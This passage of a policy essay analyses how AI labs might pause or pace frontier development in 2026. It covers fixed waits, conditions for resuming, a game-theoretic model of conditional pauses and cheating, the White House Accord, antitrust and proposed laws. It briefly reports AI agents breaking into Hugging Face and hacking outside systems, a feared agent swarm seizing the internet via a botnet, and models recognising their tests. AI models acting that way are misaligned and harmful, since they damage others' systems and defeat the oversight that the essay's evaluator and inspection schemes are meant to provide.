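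The speed of the change makes it hard to stop at a chosen level. Suppose a lab with these figures had decided to stop when AI led half of its research. If the share kept rising by about 4 percentage points a month, it would reach half in February 2027. If it kept growing at the same percentage rate as it had since February, it would reach half by October 2026. A lab that measures the share only every few months could easily pass its chosen level between measurements.

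Anthropic has chosen to slow down with a 14-day wait rather than set a point at which it would stop. Safety and security teams can use the new model during the wait, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

A fixed wait causes a proportionally longer delay as research speeds up. If a lab takes six months to get from one model to the next, a 14-day wait adds about 8 percent to that time, and 60 to 90 days adds a third to a half. If AI cut the six months to one, 14 days would add almost half, and 60 to 90 days would make the cycle three to four times as long. These figures overstate the effect, because researchers can carry on with the previous model in the meantime. The exception for safety work is also hard to enforce, because some research, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, makes it both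 safer and more useful.

### Unused computing power

Stopping early could also make later progress more abrupt. During a pause, manufacturers keep making chips and researchers keep having ideas. When the pause ends, the lab can start a much larger training run than it could have before, and may skip levels of ability that it would otherwise have reached one at a time and been able to study. At worst, the lab catches up to where it would have been without the pause. The pause would then have added time early, when there was less to learn, and taken it away from crunch time.

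The longer the pause, the bigger the jump. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold a year, the normal pace in Anthropic's policy, a lab that resumed after six weeks could train with about 13 percent more computing power, or 29 percent more including the gain from better algorithms. After three months the figures would be 32 and 73 percent, and after a year the combined increase would be ninefold.

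So the objection is weak against a pause that fits inside one lab's lead, and much stronger against a pause of a year or more. If only one lab paused, its rivals would also keep training, so the world would still encounter each new level of ability in turn. The paused lab can use its chips for safety research or for serving customers. It can also restart gradually, by limiting how much larger each training run is than the last and testing between runs. That takes extra time, which the lab should include when deciding how much of its lead to use.

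### Grounds for resuming

| Ground for resuming | Can outsiders check it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A completed safeguard | Partly; they can attack a public model's filters but can't see most internal security | The safeguard may be in place and still not work |
| A passed test | Only with access to the model and the test | The model may recognise the test |
| Outside review | Yes, if the reviewers can publish what they find | Reviewers may have no power to prevent a restart |
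| A fixed date | Yes for a release; for training, only with inside access | The work may not be finished |
| A rival catching up | Only for models the rival has released | The model is no safer than before |

Anthropic is using several conditions for resuming at once. Its 14-day wait ends on a set date. Its pause on releases lasts until its filters against misuse improve. Outsiders could judge whether that condition had been met only if they knew how many attacks a filter had to stop. Training is due to start in January if the company is satisfied with its progress by then. The 18,000 fixes are evidence of work done, but they don't show how many flaws remain.

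Outside review is the most promising ground, because a reviewer with enough access can check the others. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported Anthropic's view that a joint pause needs a credible way to show that labs have slowed down. A lab pausing alone would need the same to be believed. In October Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR, and Amodei wants such evaluators to have the access of an employee. That access would show them how the company divides its computing power between training and other work, which is the most direct sign of whether a training pause is real. For now, the evaluators' job is to verify and report, but under the law Amodei proposes, the government or licensed testers could block training as well as releases.

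Some grounds for resuming are beyond any one lab's control. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become common "until shared safety bars are established". That is a sensible aim for the industry, but a lab that resumed only once those bars existed could wait years for others to agree. The lead clause in Anthropic's policy could instead allow a lab to resume too early, because a rival can end the duty to delay without anyone having made anything safer.

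If a lab gives no specific reason for pausing, its staff have to argue about whether the model is safe enough, which nobody can prove. The downsides of waiting, such as lost sales, idle chips and a competitor's launch, are much easier to state, and they grow every week. The pause will then tend to end when money runs short or a rival pulls ahead, and the lab can say that whatever it has done by then is enough. OpenAI left itself room to do this in September, when it made its own confidence the condition for restarting.

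A rich lab may have the opposite problem and pause for too long. There is always another test to run, and a manager who restarts too early will get the blame for any accident. The pause could then go on until the lab has dropped out of the race without ever deciding to. Investors may not force an early end either. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of its delay. They might not have if the company had announced a pause with no end date.

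A lab can guard against both problems by publishing its terms before it stops. It would name the safeguard it is waiting for, the outsiders who will confirm that it works, a date for reviewing progress, and what it will do if a rival catches up first.

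## Stopping on condition that others stop

A lab that fears a rival will catch up during its pause can publicly promise to stop if certain competitors do, and keep training until they agree. This conditional pause is a third option between stopping alone and staying in the race. The lab gives up nothing if the others refuse, so it can easily make the promise, even if it doesn't mean it.

### The terms of the promise

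A lab that will pause only if its rivals do has to say which rivals it means. If the list is short, a company left off it can take the lead while the others wait, but if the list includes every serious developer in the United States and China, any one of them can prevent the pause by carrying on. A sensible list covers the labs that could overtake the leading labs before the pause ends, so a three-month pause can probably leave out a company that is six months behind.

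The promise also has to define what stops. Labs could keep training in private if it covers only releases, or continue post-training if it covers only pre-training. A cap on the computing power used for training would cover both pre-training and post-training, but it would become less restrictive as better algorithms let labs achieve more with the same chips.

If one lab breaks the deal, the others need to be free to resume, or they will fall behind by keeping their word. But if any breach ends the pause for everyone, one unauthorised experiment could restart the race. A lab could instead promise to match the breach, so that if a rival trains for two weeks, the lab may do the same and then stop again.

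Two labs that each promise to stop if the other does can also both keep racing without breaking their promises, because neither has stopped. They need a common starting date or a lab willing to stop first. Short pauses make this less risky. If the labs renew the pause every two weeks after an inspection, and the inspections work, a lab whose rival cheats loses about two weeks.

### A two-lab example

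Suppose labs A and B are level, and their leaders score the possible outcomes like this, with A's score first:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B would both rather pause together than race together. But each scores higher by racing, whether the other pauses (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0), so both race and score 1.

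Now suppose A credibly promises to pause for exactly as long as B does. B can no longer race against a paused rival, so it must choose between a score of 3 if both pause and 1 if both race, and it pauses. A no longer risks scoring 0 by pausing while B races ahead, because it restarts as soon as B does.

This works only if A can tell whether B has stopped. Suppose B announces a pause but trains a model in secret, and A has a probability *p* of noticing at once. B scores 1 if A notices and 4 if it doesn't, for an average of 4 − 3*p*. B would score 3 by actually pausing, so it gains by cheating whenever *p* is below one third. If a secret lead were worth 10 instead of 4, perhaps because the hidden model could do most of B's research, B would gain by cheating unless A had at least a 78 percent chance of noticing. The labs therefore need better inspection as a secret lead becomes more valuable.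 If neither lab can inspect the other, both may refuse a deal that both would have kept.

Real labs can hide a model for long enough to matter, as Anthropic did for six weeks with Claude Mythos Preview.

### What the labs proposed in 2026

Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Speaking to CNN, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared his situation to driving a car with a gas pedal but no brake.

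In an open letter published on 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of the leading labs asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, including Amodei, Clark and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison later put the number at 1,324. The signatories wanted the means to slow down if necessary, but they didn't call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

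Anthropic's support came through its leaders' signatures, while OpenAI also endorsed the effort as a company. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios. OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that AI might one day accelerate frontier development so much "that the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement", and that OpenAI hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. The statement doesn't define how much acceleration would be too much, so OpenAI could abide by it without ever slowing down.

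Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. In January he had considered slowing AI basically impossible because authoritarian states would carry on (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*). He said he changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective". He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

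His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

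Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Evaluators don't slow a lab down, but they could check whether it was keeping a later promise to slow down. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so even the full plan would only slow development.

Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Elon Musk also backed Amodei's call (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Berkowitz counted Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis runs, among the four big labs that endorsed a slower pace that day.

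The exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI shows how a conditional promise could start. One lab moved first, and its main rival followed within hours. But they matched each other on inspection, which is much easier than matching each other on speed. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far the companies would go in imposing limits. Anthropic's policy comes closer to a conditional pause, since Appendix A can require a delay when every close competitor has strong safety measures, but it isn't an offer that rivals can accept.

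### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. "Super Intelligence" here refers to AI in general. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence".

The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

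- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them as well;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. The process for testing models in his June executive order is also voluntary.

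None of the four layers limits how fast a company may go. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The outside auditor is probably the most useful part, because internal checks work only if managers act on them. Basu writes that while the executives were in Washington, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In November, Amodei wrote that the Accord had advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. The comparison is fair in that both are outside checks, but an auditor who reviews a lab's controls may see much less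 than an evaluator with an employee's access.

There is no sign that the Accord has slowed anyone down. OpenAI's second training halt began before the signing, and four of the six signatories released new models in the two months after it. Anthropic's later delay of its next training run didn't depend on the other signatories doing the same.

### Competition law

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement between competitors to hold back better products is close to a textbook violation, and good motives are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers ban competitive bidding, even though the society argued that cheap engineering might be unsafe.

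A lab that says "we will stop if you do" is in a less certain position than one that stops on its own, because a rival's acceptance may create an agreement between the two labs, even if they never met.

By 20 September, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements. The complaint quotes Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman's remark that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The alleged victims include paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

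The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement, not just that several executives said similar things on the same day. But even a weak case gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a pause with each other.

Amodei's solution is government permission. Constantin points out that the labs have nobody in Europe to ask for a similar waiver, so this might not be enough for companies that sell worldwide. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Their suspicion is more convincing for safety talks than for limits on speed. Labs can usually compare test methods or warn each other about incidents without agreeing to produce less, but a joint pause is such an agreement.

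Congress could exempt only agreements to pause from antitrust law, on the condition that labs publish the terms, set an end date and don't coordinate on prices or customers. Or the government could impose the pause itself. Labs wouldn't need an exemption then, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other.

### Developers outside the deal

Unless the leading American labs are willing to lose their lead over everyone else, they can pause together only until others catch up. Judging by how far open-weight models generally lagged in early December, that would take around three months. A lab that paused alone might have only a few weeks before another American lab passed it.

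Developers outside a joint pause might also progress more slowly, because they would have fewer new models to copy. One way to copy a model is distillation, or training another model on its answers. Willison reports that Amodei has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

Open weights are a harder problem because, even with an agreement, nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The labs disagree on what to do. Days before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, several companies signed a letter in favour of open-weight models. Anthropic didn't sign, though it said it had never advocated banning such models.

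Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. These aims partly conflict. The controls help preserve the lead that would let the United States pause without falling behind, but they also give Chinese officials a reason to see any proposed slowdown as another way to hold China back. So far the two governments have taken a small step. Amodei's November essay welcomes a White House move to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help in an emergency, but it wouldn't show either government what the other was training.

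*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a much more ambitious plan. It would halt dangerous advances in capability but let people keep using current, safe AI. The agreement would limit the size of training runs, and inspectors would track AI chips to verify compliance. Tracking chips makes sense because a frontier run needs so many of them. But inspectors would have to find the chips already in use, and the limit would have to be lowered as algorithms improved.

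### Inspecting a rival's lab

Two labs could each check that the other has stopped through a third party they both trust. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. An organisation with staff in both labs could tell each one whether the other had stopped training, without revealing how either company's models worked. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November.

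In the two-lab example, evaluators raise *p*, the chance of catching a cheat. They could probably raise it a lot for pre-training, since a large run is hard to miss from inside the company. Smaller experiments are easier to hide or to describe as safety research, and some of them are also safety research. Evaluators can also miss what the company itself doesn't know. For example, OpenAI was still finding out in late September what its agents had done over the summer.

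Evaluators at a lab that has volunteered for inspection also have less power than bank supervisors, because the lab can limit their access or end the arrangement. Doing so during a joint pause, however, would itself warn the other labs.

### Whether the leaders gain

Critics also suspect that a joint slowdown would protect the companies that are already ahead. Dave Karpf makes this case in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. The company was also preparing to sell shares and talking about a $30 trillion market.

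Amodei gives critics some support when he writes in his essay that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every lab stops on the same day, the leader keeps its lead until the pause ends. New companies would also find it harder to pay for audits and evaluators, which incumbents can easily afford.

The labs could avoid much of this by agreeing on a maximum capability instead of a stopping date. The followers could then keep going until they reached it, and the leader would lose its lead while it waited. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower similarly catches up before both firms slow down. Developers far below the maximum wouldn't need expensive inspections. A leader that wanted a pause for safety should be willing to accept these terms, while one that wanted to protect its position would probably insist on a common date.

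Karpf's main objection would remain even if the companies wrote better terms, because he doesn't think the industry should police itself at all.

### A legal power to block releases

Congress could take part of the decision away from the labs. As of 4 December 2026, its members had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law, according to the AI policy publication Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside the labs and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

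A regulator with the power to block releases would make it much easier for a lab to withhold a dangerous model. The lab would no longer have to worry that a rival would start selling an equally dangerous one the next month, provided the regulator treated both alike. It also wouldn't need the rival's promise or an antitrust waiver. But labs might come to rely on the regulator's judgement and submit models that they would once have held back.

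This power would do less to help a lab pause training, because its rivals could still build more capable models and use them internally. Limits on the growth of capabilities would directly address the lab's fear of falling behind. Amodei's November outline for legislation proposes similar limits, with speed limits on AI that improves itself and rules on how fast the frontier advances, along with risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators.

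Any such law may come too late for the next few decisions. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, which would be mid-2028 even if Congress had passed the bill in December 2026. The 6-to-12-month window in Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents ends in September 2027. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, because they are so slow.
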